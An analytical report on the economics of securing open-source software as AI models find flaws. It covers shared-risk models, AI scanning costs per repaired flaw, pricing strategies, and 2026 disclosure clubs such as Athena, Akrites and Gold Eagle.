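The table gives the airline's expected cost. If the partner screens, the airline saves $15 by screening too. If the partner does not, screening costs the airline $5 more than it saves. The airline's own precautions are then worth $180 instead of $200, because a plane can be destroyed only once and, one time in ten, the partner's bag would have destroyed it anyway. The outcome is therefore stable if both airlines screen or if neither does, although each airline's expected cost is $95 higher if neither does.

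In general, with p as the chance of a loss from an airline's own bags, q as the chance of one from the partner's, L as the loss and c as the cost of screening, there are two stable outcomes whenever

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

This problem is worse for computer networks than for airlines, because a bomb explodes only once, while one infected computer can infect all the others. If n − 1 other computers are unprotected, the most an owner should pay for protection falls to pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the same probabilities and loss, that is $180 with one unprotected neighbor, about $77 with nine and about $1 with 49. A hospital may reasonably doubt that paying a technician to install updates promptly is worthwhile if attackers can still get in through a dozen suppliers.

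This problem can be cheaper to solve than ordinary free riding. In the two-airline example, a subsidy of just over $5 is enough to make screening worthwhile for one airline whatever the other does. The other then has its own reason to screen and needs no subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal compare this to tipping, where enough people change their behavior that the rest follow. A companion paper, *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003), examines the conditions for tipping among firms that differ from one another.

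The model is an imperfect guide to software because it treats the chance of an attack as fixed. Real attackers look for the easiest targets, which gives each firm an extra reason not to be the only one unprotected. The model also assumes that protection works completely against direct attacks, and it doesn't fit every shared risk. When enough people are vaccinated against a disease, the remaining person has less reason to get a vaccine, not more. Anderson and Moore describe the model as one where one person's precautions may discourage other people's. That description fits vaccination, but on computer networks precautions may encourage others to protect themselves.

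### When the people who decide do not bear the losses

Anderson and Moore argue that security often fails because the person guarding a system is not the person who suffers when it breaks. Their main example is bank card fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a transaction, the bank generally had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with saying that their cash machines were secure and the customer must be wrong. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. If they are right, a large security budget is weak evidence of security when the people spending it do not bear the losses from their mistakes.

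Another example comes from Varian. Around 2000, a typical computer virus made the infected computer take part in an attack on the website of a company such as Microsoft. A computer owner might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not to protect Microsoft.

Buyers put little pressure on careless suppliers because they mostly cannot recognize them. Anderson and Moore explain this with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. If a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which, buyers will offer at most $1,500. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price drops toward $1,000. Similarly, customers who cannot tell which software is secure will not pay extra for security, and a company that spends an extra six months on testing loses customers to one that ships early.

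A router containing an old copy of wolfSSL looks the same in the shop as one with a new copy. AI may make it somewhat easier for buyers to tell such products apart, at least when the code is open source. A corporate buyer that can have a codebase searched for $30 to $150, as Provos did, can compare products in a way that was not possible when Anderson and Moore wrote. But the buyer needs to know what code the product contains and have someone who can tell real flaws from false alarms.

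Attackers don't face the same weak incentives as users. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from a US think tank, points out that a criminal can make millions from a single ransomware attack, while the gains from better security are spread among many users, each of whom relies on the others to find the bugs.

### What open-source software is worth

Samuelson's rule requires an estimate of users' gains. People who want more money for open source often cite $8.8 trillion, a figure from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. Whitacre (2024) explains the calculation in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. Hoffmann and his colleagues took widely used packages as they stood at the end of 2020 and used a standard formula for programming costs to estimate that rewriting them all once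 would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it, as though every company had to write its own copy, which produced the $8.8 trillion figure.

Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, objects that if open source disappeared, companies would not each rewrite the packages they use. Somebody would write each package once and sell it to everyone. An appendix to the working paper estimates the value this way and gets only $177 million. That seems too low, since it is about 4% of the cost of writing the code once, but Whitacre's objection to the $8.8 trillion estimate is a good one.

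Other details also suggest caution about the estimate. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. More than $5 trillion of the value comes from one programming language, Go, according to heise online's *Harvard study*, although Go was not among the ten most used languages in the data that Whitacre checked. Funders may find it more useful that about 5% of developers produced 96% of the value to users. If this is even roughly right, a funder could protect most of the value by helping a fairly small number of people.

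These figures estimate the value of having the software at all, so they don't measure the return on security spending. That return depends on how much a further $200,000 of security work would reduce users' losses. A large, well-tested program that has a thousand corporate users and would cost $10 million to rewrite would count for $10 billion in the estimate, but another scan may be worth very little if earlier scans have already removed nearly all its serious flaws. A small encryption library with the same number of users that would cost $100,000 to rewrite would count for a hundredth as much, yet a flaw in it could expose every connection those users make.

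A proper estimate would multiply the reduction in the chance of a break-in by the loss a break-in would cause, and add this up over all users. The losses are sometimes known afterwards. IFP notes that single vulnerabilities in open-source code have caused billions of dollars in damage, while the budgets of Alpha-Omega, a program that funds the security of such code, have historically been in the low millions. This gap makes underspending likely, but does not show how much damage a bigger budget would have prevented.

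The reduction in risk is harder to know, and depends partly on Rescorla's question of whether removing flaws makes any difference. Anderson and Moore cite two studies that give some reason to think it does. One found that different people tend to discover the same flaws, so a defender may remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. The other found that the rate of new discoveries in the unchanged core of a free operating system fell over six years, as expected if the flaws were running out. Both studies predate AI scanning by two decades, and stronger models may find whole groups of flaws that earlier searchers missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox.

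### Do large companies already pay enough?

Large technology companies already do much of this work. Google maintains V8, for example, and companies employ many Linux developers. Wladawsky-Berger summarizes a November 2025 Linux Foundation survey with 567 usable responses, in which 72% of organizations said they contributed to open source and, on average, they reported $2.50 of benefits for every $1 of cost. If that is accurate, many companies can justify contributing on financial grounds alone.

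The survey probably overstates the benefits of contributing to open source. The Linux Foundation depends on corporate members, respondents estimated their own benefits, and organizations that care about open source are more likely to complete a 59-question survey about it. The contributions also include new features, event sponsorship and help in forums, so the figures do not measure the return on an extra dollar spent on security.

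One incentive in the survey does apply to security. A company that fixes a flaw only in its own copy of a program has to reapply the fix every time the original changes. The surveyed organizations kept an average of 86 such copies, and each copy took about 60 hours of work per release. Giving the patch to the maintainers avoids that work. This gives a company a strong reason to share a patch it has already written, but no reason to look for flaws that have not yet caused it problems.

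Varian's model also suggests that companies will pay to secure software in which one of them has a lot at stake, but neglect software that thousands of users each need a little. Even a company that pays will tend to stop once its own interests are served, as the cloud company did after one round.

### Can users organize themselves?

People often contribute to a shared good even when they would gain more by free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes a common laboratory test of this. Ten students receive €10 each and may put any part of it into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20. But each euro a student puts in returns only 20 cents to that student, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. In practice, contributions usually total 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best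 for the group. They fall as the game goes on and rise when the players can talk face to face.

People contribute partly because they think it is fair, because others are watching or because they enjoy it. Enjoyment probably explains a good deal of open-source software. It may also explain why security falls behind, since writing a new video decoder is more fun than checking 200 reports about an old one.

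As Olson proposed, groups can also tie the public good to something that members want for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that offers its members outings, and early unions, which provided cheap insurance. British lighthouses often collected fees from ships in port, where a captain could not avoid paying. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags transferred from airlines that did not. A group of banks could similarly fund repairs to the software libraries they share and require their suppliers to join.

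In the example of the 10,000 firms, a club of 400 could pay for the first round at $500 each, and every member would save $1,000. But a firm outside the club would save the same $1,000 and pay nothing. The club could announce that it will do the work only if 400 firms sign up, which gives a firm a reason to join if it thinks the total might otherwise fall short. Experiments suggest that this is risky, because when organizers set a higher threshold, people contribute more but the group is less likely to reach it.

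Bargaining works best among a few people who know each other. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for a way to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. A popular library has more users than that, spread across many countries, and some do not know they use it. Users would also have a reason to understate the library's value to them if their share of the bill depended on the value they reported. Economists have designed payment schemes that reward honest reports, but these can require very large side payments. A club is therefore most likely to work for an industry with a few dozen large firms and a known list of shared software.

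### Does public money replace private money?

If a government or charity pays for security work, the companies that were paying may stop, and Varian's total-effort case implies that they would. The user with the most at stake wants a certain total and does not care who supplies it, so every outside dollar lets that user spend a dollar less. In the example, if a government pays for the first $200,000 of work, the cloud company has only $150,000 to gain from the second round, so it pays for nothing and the library is no safer than before.

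In practice, displacement is usually much smaller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of US public radio found that each dollar of government money reduced private giving by 12 to 19 cents. During one on-air fundraising campaign, listeners pledged more after hearing about another person's large gift. But people often give to radio stations out of loyalty or a sense of fairness, and a company's finance department may behave more like the cloud company.

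The closest evidence on AI bug-finding comes from Mosk, who found that outside researchers turned to other companies' code once Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview. The scans seem to have displaced some human effort, but much of it went to software that needed it more. However, those researchers were free to look elsewhere, and a company that saves money on securing one library doesn't have to spend it on securing another.

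Displacement also depends on which step the money pays for. A grant for finding flaws or writing patches can replace work that a large user would have funded. A grant for installing updates on a shared network may instead encourage others to spend more, because each protected machine makes precautions more worthwhile for its neighbors. For searches and patches, a funder could offer to pay for the second to sixth rounds only after the cloud company has paid for the first. The funder would need to know how much the company would have spent without help, and a company hoping for a subsidy has good reason to understate that amount.

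## What AI bug-finding costs and how its sellers set prices

The example of the 10,000 firms used an invented price of $200,000 for each round of security work. AI companies publish enough prices to estimate the real cost, most of which is probably for people's time rather than AI.

### List prices

AI companies charge by the token, a short fragment of text, and tokens a model writes (output) cost several times more than tokens it reads (input). Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much in June, and Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40, costs about a third of Mythos Preview's April price.

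A model looking for flaws rereads the same code many times. Sellers store text the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic cut this charge in September but left its main rates unchanged, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The charge for Fable 5.2 is now $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal rate. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud bills, reports that Mythos 5.2 has the same rates.

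Suppose a search uses 10 million tokens, as Provos's did, and that 8 million of them are re-read text, 1.5 million are new text and 0.5 million are the model's own writing. With Mythos 5.2 it would cost

8 × $0.20 + 1.5 × $8 + 0.5 × $40 = $33.60

Without the discount for re-reading, it would cost $96. The table applies the same split to the products on OpenAI's price list and leaves out a small charge for storing text. The price of GPT-6 Cyber comes from TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory page that took the figure from OpenAI's documentation.

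| Product | Million tokens read | Million re-read | Million written | Example search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $33.60 |
| Daybreak Blue (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $19.20 |
| Daybreak Red (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | $12.50 | $1.25 | $75 | $66.25 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $2 | $100 | $96.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheap general model | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.48 |

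OpenAI guaranteed the promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol, and so for Daybreak Blue, only until November 21.

The last column does not rank the models by value, because they differ in what they find and how many tokens they use. In tests Provos described on APNIC's blog, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per search, nearly three times as many as the Claude models, so it lost most of its price advantage over Sonnet. A newer model can also cost more to use even if its price per token is lower. CloudZero reports that at maximum effort, Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, although each token costs 20% less.

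Claude Security, the product that runs Mythos scans for business customers, has no fee of its own. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, customers pay for the tokens, but they need an Enterprise plan. tl;dv, a software company, puts the cheapest Enterprise plan at $20 a month per user with a minimum of 20 users, or $4,800 a year before any scans. A library with two maintainers would still have to pay for 20 users. The terms also limit scans to a company's own code and the open-source code included in it. A bank may therefore scan the copy of wolfSSL in its own systems, but an outside volunteer may not use the product to check wolfSSL for its maintainers.

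Buyers used to know even less about prices. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* notes that Daybreak's page originally listed no prices and told buyers to contact sales. Buyers can now look up the price of a token, but they still can't tell how many tokens a search will take. Trent Brunson of the security firm Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that hunting for flaws with Claude was like visiting "a fancy restaurant with no prices on the menu". Trail of Bits has its own cheaper open-source tool, but the complaint is fair. Claude Security does at least let customers set a spending limit.

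### What a whole search costs

The best published figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic. They first had the model rate each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file of fixed numbers might get a 1, and one that handles data from the internet a 5. They then ran many copies of the model, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Giving each copy its own file reduced the chance of paying to find the same flaw hundreds of times.

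A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

Provos's figure of $30 to $150 is far lower because it covers one search. Two scans of the same code can give different results, so repeating a search may be worthwhile, and the total cost depends largely on how thorough the buyer wants to be. A single pass is cheap even across thousands of projects. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, scanned 3,915 projects and reported 14,090 new vulnerabilities. If each project had cost as much as one of Provos's searches, the campaign would have cost about $117,000 to $587,000, or $8 to $42 per reported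 vulnerability.

In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable, which tested the model for more than 500 hours, estimated that using it as a continuous scanner could cost up to $500,000 a year per full-time employee. At Mythos 5.2's rates, the same use would cost about $160,000. Tenable sells conventional scanning tools, so it has a reason to stress the expense.

### The cost of one repaired flaw

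A scan that costs $20,000 does not deliver repaired software for $20,000. Somebody has to review each candidate, meaning each suspected flaw that the model reports, and then fix the real ones. The cost of one repaired flaw is

(S + C × r + F × p) / F

where S is the cost of scanning, C is the number of candidates, r is the cost of reviewing one candidate, F is the number of flaws repaired and p is the cost of repairing one. The review cost covers every candidate, because people spend time on false alarms too.

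The OpenBSD campaign gives a published figure for S, $20,000. The rest of this calculation needs assumptions:

- The "several dozen" findings are 40 candidates.
- 36 of them are real, in line with the roughly 90% that outside firms confirmed among Mythos Preview's more serious findings in open-source software, and the maintainers repair all 36.
- A review takes 4 hours and a repair 16 hours. These are guesses.
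- An hour is worth $100, whether or not anybody pays the maintainers for it.

Scanning then costs $20,000, review $16,000 and repair $57,600, for a total of $93,600, or $2,600 per repaired flaw. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. It treats the $20,000 as a bill at April's list price.

| Case | Scanning | Review | Repair | Total per repaired flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
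| April price | $556 | $444 | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| Mythos 5.2 price, same number of tokens | $178 | $444 | $1,600 | $2,222 |
| Free scanning | $0 | $444 | $1,600 | $2,044 |
| Mythos 5.2 price, only 15% of candidates real | $178 | $2,667 | $1,600 | $4,444 |
| Mythos 5.2 price, repairs take 4 hours | $178 | $444 | $400 | $1,022 |
| Mythos 5.2 price, a repeat campaign that finds 4 real flaws | $1,600 | $444 | $1,600 | $3,644 |

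Between April and November, the price of scanning fell by about two-thirds, but the cost of a repaired flaw fell by only 15%. Making scans free would lower that cost by another 8%. If AI-written patches cut repair time to four hours, people's time would still make up more than 80% of the cost.

Review becomes the largest cost when false alarms are common. The 15% in the table comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. HeroDevs, a company that supports outdated open-source software, reports that curl's maintainers confirm vulnerabilities in 15% to 16% of the reports they receive. They have to read the other reports too. Many of these describe real bugs that do not affect security, so reading them may still be worthwhile.

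Review time depends on the kind of flaw. When a flaw corrupts memory, a testing tool can confirm it automatically by making the program crash. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 such bugs that an older Claude model had found in Firefox, and all were real. A flaw in a program's logic, such as one that lets the wrong user log in, usually causes no crash, so a person has to work out whether the behavior is wrong.

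Scanning can become expensive again once earlier campaigns have removed most of the flaws, as the last row of the table shows. But the buyer gets more than that row shows, because a thorough search that finds few flaws gives some assurance that the software is safe.

These are large sums for a small foundation. If its whole annual budget were $100,000, which is another assumption, one campaign like the OpenBSD one would have cost nearly all of it in April and would cost $80,000 now. By comparison, curl's bug bounty program paid a little over $90,000 for 81 confirmed vulnerabilities over seven years, according to HeroDevs. That is about $13,000 a year, enough for five or six repairs at the costs estimated here. Yet curl is on course to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. At a 15% confirmation rate, that means more than 300 reports, and at four hours each, about 1,300 hours of review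 before anyone writes a patch.

### What a scan costs the seller

Training a model is a fixed cost, the same whether customers run one scan or a million. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship general model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 specialized processors, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The marginal cost of a scan is tiny by comparison, mostly electricity and time on a few processors, and it has been falling. OpenAI launched two cheaper GPT-6 models at half the price of their predecessors or less, and attributed the lower prices to better ways of running models and storing processed text (Franzen 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

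Prices are at best a rough guide to marginal cost, because they also depend on competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI responded in July by cutting the price of the weakest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and the middle one by 20%. It did not cut the price of the strongest model, which presumably had fewer competitors.

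It is hard to say how much of the fixed cost security customers should cover. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws, and these abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic would therefore have paid for most of the training anyway to serve programmers, scientists and other customers. Serving security customers adds the costs of vetting applicants and watching for misuse, and can also require specialized training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, for example, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws.

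The cost of a scan also depends on whether the seller has processors to spare. A free scan costs the seller little more than electricity if some are idle, but if all are busy, it takes the place of a scan that somebody would have paid for. AI companies therefore charge according to urgency. Anthropic halves its rates for batch jobs, which can wait, and doubles them for a fast mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI limits how fast each customer can use its models, and its *Daybreak Red* ties those limits to usage tiers, which rise with spending. A maintainer with little to spend may therefore have to scan slowly even after getting approval.

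Open-source work can often run as a batch job at night, when processors are free, because a short delay usually matters little when a flaw has been in a library for eighteen years. However, TrustList reports that GPT-6 Cyber does not support batch jobs.

### Three ways to set a price

Suppose a seller has to recover $100 million of development costs from scanning, and each scan uses $20 of computing. Companies will buy a million scans even at $120 each. Volunteers want another 200,000 scans but can pay at most $30 each.

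If the seller charges $20 a scan, the marginal cost of the computing, everyone who values a scan at more than that can buy one. Once the model exists, this is the most efficient price. But the seller never recovers the $100 million it spent building the model, and has no commercial reason to build the next one unless a government or the buyers of other services pay for it.

If only the companies buy, the average cost of a scan is $120. A seller that charges $120 breaks even, but the volunteers buy nothing, although each would have paid $10 more than it costs to run a scan. Average-cost pricing can also be unstable. If a tenth of the companies leave, the same development costs are spread over 900,000 scans and the price has to rise to about $131, which may drive more companies away.

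The seller could instead charge volunteers $30 and companies $118. The volunteers then contribute $2 million toward development, the companies save $2 a scan, and the seller still breaks even. Economists call this price discrimination, and it can leave everybody better off, as it does here.

Price discrimination works only if the seller can tell groups of customers apart and stop the favored group from reselling. Gated access makes both easier, because the AI company already checks who its customers are. A bank might ask a volunteer maintainer to scan a shared library at the discounted price, but this would do little harm, since any patch would help all the library's users. The seller would mainly need to stop volunteers from scanning the bank's private code, and it could do so by limiting the discount to public code.

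AI companies already charge different customers different amounts. Anthropic negotiates discounts from its standard rates, which presumably favor large buyers. Its Enterprise plan has a 20-user minimum, so a team of two pays the equivalent of $200 a month per person, while a team of twenty pays $20. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for Astra, which may reflect the cost of specialized training or security teams' willingness to pay more. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidized use.

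But price discrimination does not help a maintainer who cannot pay even the $20. It also becomes costly when computing capacity is scarce, because a volunteer who pays $30 may displace a company that would have paid $118. Limiting the discount to hours of low demand would avoid most of that loss.

### The case for market prices

The best argument for selling scans commercially is that the revenue pays for better models. Mythos 5.2 finds flaws that its predecessors missed, and companies would have less reason to build such models if they had to give the results away. But charging maintainers who have no money raises no revenue. Giving one of them a free scan costs the seller the computing, plus any sales it loses because companies that use the library stop scanning it themselves. Those lost sales could be substantial for a popular library, though if fifty banks were paying for nearly identical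 scans, much of that revenue came from duplicated work.

Prices also ration computing quickly. A hospital under attack can pay for the fast mode and get its answer sooner, while a company doing a routine check takes the batch rate. A committee would need time to learn which was more urgent. But prices rank users by what they are able and willing to pay, which may be very different from what their use of computing is worth to everyone. An advertising agency writing slogans may outbid a volunteer whose scan would protect 10,000 firms, because those firms don't add their own money to the volunteer's bid.

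Paying by the token also discourages waste. Tenable concluded that the model makes economic sense only where a company chooses its targets deliberately, and a company with free, unlimited scans would have less reason to do so. Maintainers, however, already have a strong reason to be selective, because in the worked example even a free scan leaves them with about $2,000 of labor for every flaw they repair. A monthly cap on free use would stop most of the remaining waste without turning away people who have no budget.

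Token prices do much less to limit the waste that falls on other people. In January 2026, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying rewards for finding flaws because checking worthless AI-generated reports had become too burdensome. The people who sent those reports had paid very little to produce them, and token prices don't cover the maintainer's time. Someone deciding whether to run another scan and submit the results has no financial reason to consider the $400 that each review might cost.

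Finally, sales show what customers value. If hospitals buy a scanner and banks don't, its maker learns something about where the tool works, and more reliably than from any survey. Sales don't show this reliably when the buyer is a volunteer. A maintainer who turns down a $150 scan may think it worthless or may not have $150, and the seller can't tell which. To learn what securing the maintainer's library is worth, a seller would have to offer something for sale to the companies that depend on it.

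## Paid subscriptions and members-only access to fixes

Nobody can charge companies for a patch that anyone may copy, but some companies that depend on the patched library will pay to get it sooner. In the summer of 2026, several firms and foundations set up schemes to collect flaws that AI finds in open-source software and organize the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five in two months.

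Saini writes in *Security and Vendor response*, an article for the British open technology organization OpenUK, that the commercial schemes share a design. Members pool the flaws that their AI models have found. The operator writes and tests patches under an embargo, in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date. Subscribers or approved members receive the patches before the public does, which makes a patch a club good during the embargo.

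### How Athena works

Chainguard, a US company that sells rebuilt and tested copies of open-source software, launched a club called Athena on June 15. Chainguard (2026) named ten partners, among them the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare, and the consultancy PwC. By November the club had 28 members, including Chainguard.

Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* explains that companies discover many of these flaws while testing their own systems. For example, a bank tells a model to break into one of its applications, and the model does so through a flaw in an open-source library that the application uses. The bank can fix its own code, but it has no obvious place to take a working exploit for somebody else's.

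With Athena, the bank sends the finding through an encrypted portal and chooses how widely to share it and how long to keep it secret. Chainguard merges duplicates, traces when the mistake entered the code and checks whether the newest version of the library still contains it. It then builds a private, corrected version for members.

Security and network companies in the club receive details that help them block attacks. Cloudflare, for example, handles traffic on its way to many websites and can reject requests that match an exploit. Each company first describes in writing what it can block and how much notice it needs, and a Chainguard employee checks the description.

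Some flaws remain only in old versions of a library and often have no CVE number, so ordinary scanning tools do not warn people who still use those versions. For each such flaw, Chainguard publishes a record that these tools can read. If the newest version is also vulnerable, the fix goes to Akrites, a Linux Foundation program that works with the maintainers.

The table shows who gets a fix and when, based on Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*.

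| Who | When | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Athena members | For 30 days before disclosure | Private corrected versions, ready to install |
| Other customers of Chainguard Libraries, a paid product | Disclosure day | The members' patches, through the product |
| Everyone else, if only old versions have the flaw | Disclosure day | A patch file to apply themselves |
| Everyone else, if the newest version has the flaw | When the project releases the fix | A normal update |

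The public has waited longer than planned. At the launch in June, Chainguard had already shipped 2,000 patches, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected the first disclosures in about a month, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. The disclosures began on September 28. If any of those patches fixed flaws that were still secret, members could have had them for 15 weeks before the public did.

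Few fixes had reached the original projects by July. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* reports that about 6% of the findings from one major program had been fixed there, and estimates that even well-run disclosure might reach half of the projects at best. Many maintainers have moved on, are exhausted or cannot be found.

### Akrites and Gold Eagle

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on June 25 to give maintainers one team to deal with instead of dozens of companies. The founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Vodafone and Chainguard (Linux Foundation, 2026). Each member pays a fee in one of three tiers and lends one to ten engineers (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Alpha-Omega, the foundation's security fund, supplied the initial money.

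Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. At the $400 per review assumed earlier, maintainers would have to do up to $120,000 of repeated work for every thousand reports that reached them separately.

Outsiders benefit from Akrites because the fixes go back into the original projects, where anyone can use them. Robinson also plans to publish the software that runs its reporting platform. But some outsiders may benefit sooner than others. In an open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' members promise to help critical infrastructure before attackers strike. This probably means telling some operators early, though they don't say which ones or how early.

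Some open-source developers distrust the plan. On a security mailing list in July, Eli Schwartz worried that Akrites would publish its own version of a program if the maintainers did not fix it "fast enough". Wheeler (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, pointed to the promise in the launch announcement to return fixes to each project. According to that announcement, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" only for critical packages with no active maintainer. The announcement does not define "active", so it is unclear whether a volunteer who answers messages once a month would count.

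The White House launched Gold Eagle, the US government's equivalent, on July 14 under a June executive order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another law firm, Steptoe, says the officials responsible are the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are supposed to stop different groups from scanning the same code, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

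Taxpayers pay for at least part of Gold Eagle. At its launch, observers believed that it would use VINCE, a reporting system that CISA sponsored and Carnegie Mellon University hosted. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA replaced VINCE on September 17 with a version that the agency pays for and runs itself. Companies and individuals outside government can report flaws, and any patch that a project publishes as a result protects everyone who installs it. But security experts quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* doubted that Gold Eagle would do much about the shortage of people to fix flaws.

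### What a head start is worth

Clubs can address free riding by giving their members fixes early. In the earlier example, 400 of the 10,000 firms that shared a library could have funded $200,000 of security work by paying $500 each, but the other firms would have got the same $1,000 of protection free.

Now suppose that attackers are scanning the library too, so each day a firm waits for the fixes costs it $20 of that $1,000. An outsider that waits 30 days loses $600 and keeps $400. A member pays $500 and keeps $500, so joining leaves a firm $100 better off.

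The 9,600 outsiders together are $3.84 million better off than if nobody had paid for the work. But waiting costs them $5.76 million, far more than the $200,000 it raises. A larger club can do less harm. With 4,000 members, the fee falls to $50, and a three-day head start, worth $60, makes joining worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out people who benefit when somebody else gets the early fix. A bank that gets the fix early also protects its customers, and a filter at Cloudflare protects websites whose owners have never heard of Athena. Chainguard hopes to protect rural water plants and small hospitals this way, without requiring them to do anything. However, a filter can stop only attacks that pass through a partner's network or products.

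Companies can also sell help that doesn't depend on secrecy. In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced a service called Lightwell, backed by a promised $5 billion. A bank, for example, may run a five-year-old version of a library because upgrading would break other programs. Lightwell adapts fixes to that version, tests them and delivers them to subscribers. Lightwell's clearinghouse became generally available in October, according to *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (Hall, 2026).

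Lightwell also gives customers early fixes, but the work of adapting those fixes would be worth paying for even if everyone learned of a flaw on the same day. A company that earns most of its money from this work has less reason to make the public wait.

### Who gets protected first

Saini objects that companies are repairing shared software first for organizations that can pay, and that everyone else may come to depend on this arrangement. A hospital may use the same free software library as a bank but get the fix a month later because it has no subscription. It may also lack approval to use a model that could find the flaw.

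Chainguard replies that publishing a fix too early would put more people in danger. In its own tests, an advisory became a working exploit in less than an hour. The company therefore wants to make as many systems as possible safe before publication by sharing the fix early with organizations that can keep it secret. Saini accepts that this reasoning is "not obviously wrong".

This is a good argument for a short embargo, but the statistics Chainguard cites count against a long one. By one estimate, attacks on exploited flaws now start, on average, seven days before the patch is public. Another figure, from the security firm CrowdStrike, is that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws before disclosure. Once attackers know about a flaw, withholding the patch from the hospital no longer hides the flaw from them.

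As with access to models, the need to vet members is not a reason to charge all of them. A club could charge banks and admit hospitals free. The banks would still have a reason to pay, since vetting would stop them from posing as hospitals.

Admitting more organizations increases the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given fix in a month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25% with 28 members and 98% with 400. Cutting the embargo to three days would reduce the risk with 400 members to about 33%, if the risk is spread evenly over the month. A large club therefore needs a short embargo, and organizations that cannot install a patch within days may benefit more from a partner's filter than from membership.

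Chainguard argues that the danger depends on how many secret flaws a club holds at one time, so an operator that fixes and discloses flaws quickly can safely handle many. "If our pool is growing, we're failing," the company wrote in July. By that standard, Athena probably failed during its first summer. It had processed 20,000 findings by mid-June and 40,000 by early July, but it did not begin disclosing them until the end of September. Some of those flaws were already gone from the newest versions, so Athena held fewer secrets than it had findings.

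### Why a club gains from delay

Firms join a club to avoid waiting, so the longer outsiders wait, the more the operator can charge. If a day's wait costs a firm $20, the highest fee it will pay for a head start of T days is

$20 × T

An operator with 400 members could charge each of them $600 to get fixes 30 days before everyone else, and make $40,000 after paying for the $200,000 of work. If it extended the head start to 45 days, it could charge $900 and make $160,000, but the extra 15 days would cost non-members another $2.88 million. The operator earns $8,000 in fees for each day of delay, which costs non-members $192,000.

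A subscription service can leave non-members without fixes even if its operator does not deliberately hold them back. Finding a maintainer, explaining the flaw and revising the patch take staff time and bring in no subscriptions, so a company that is short of engineers may keep putting this work off.

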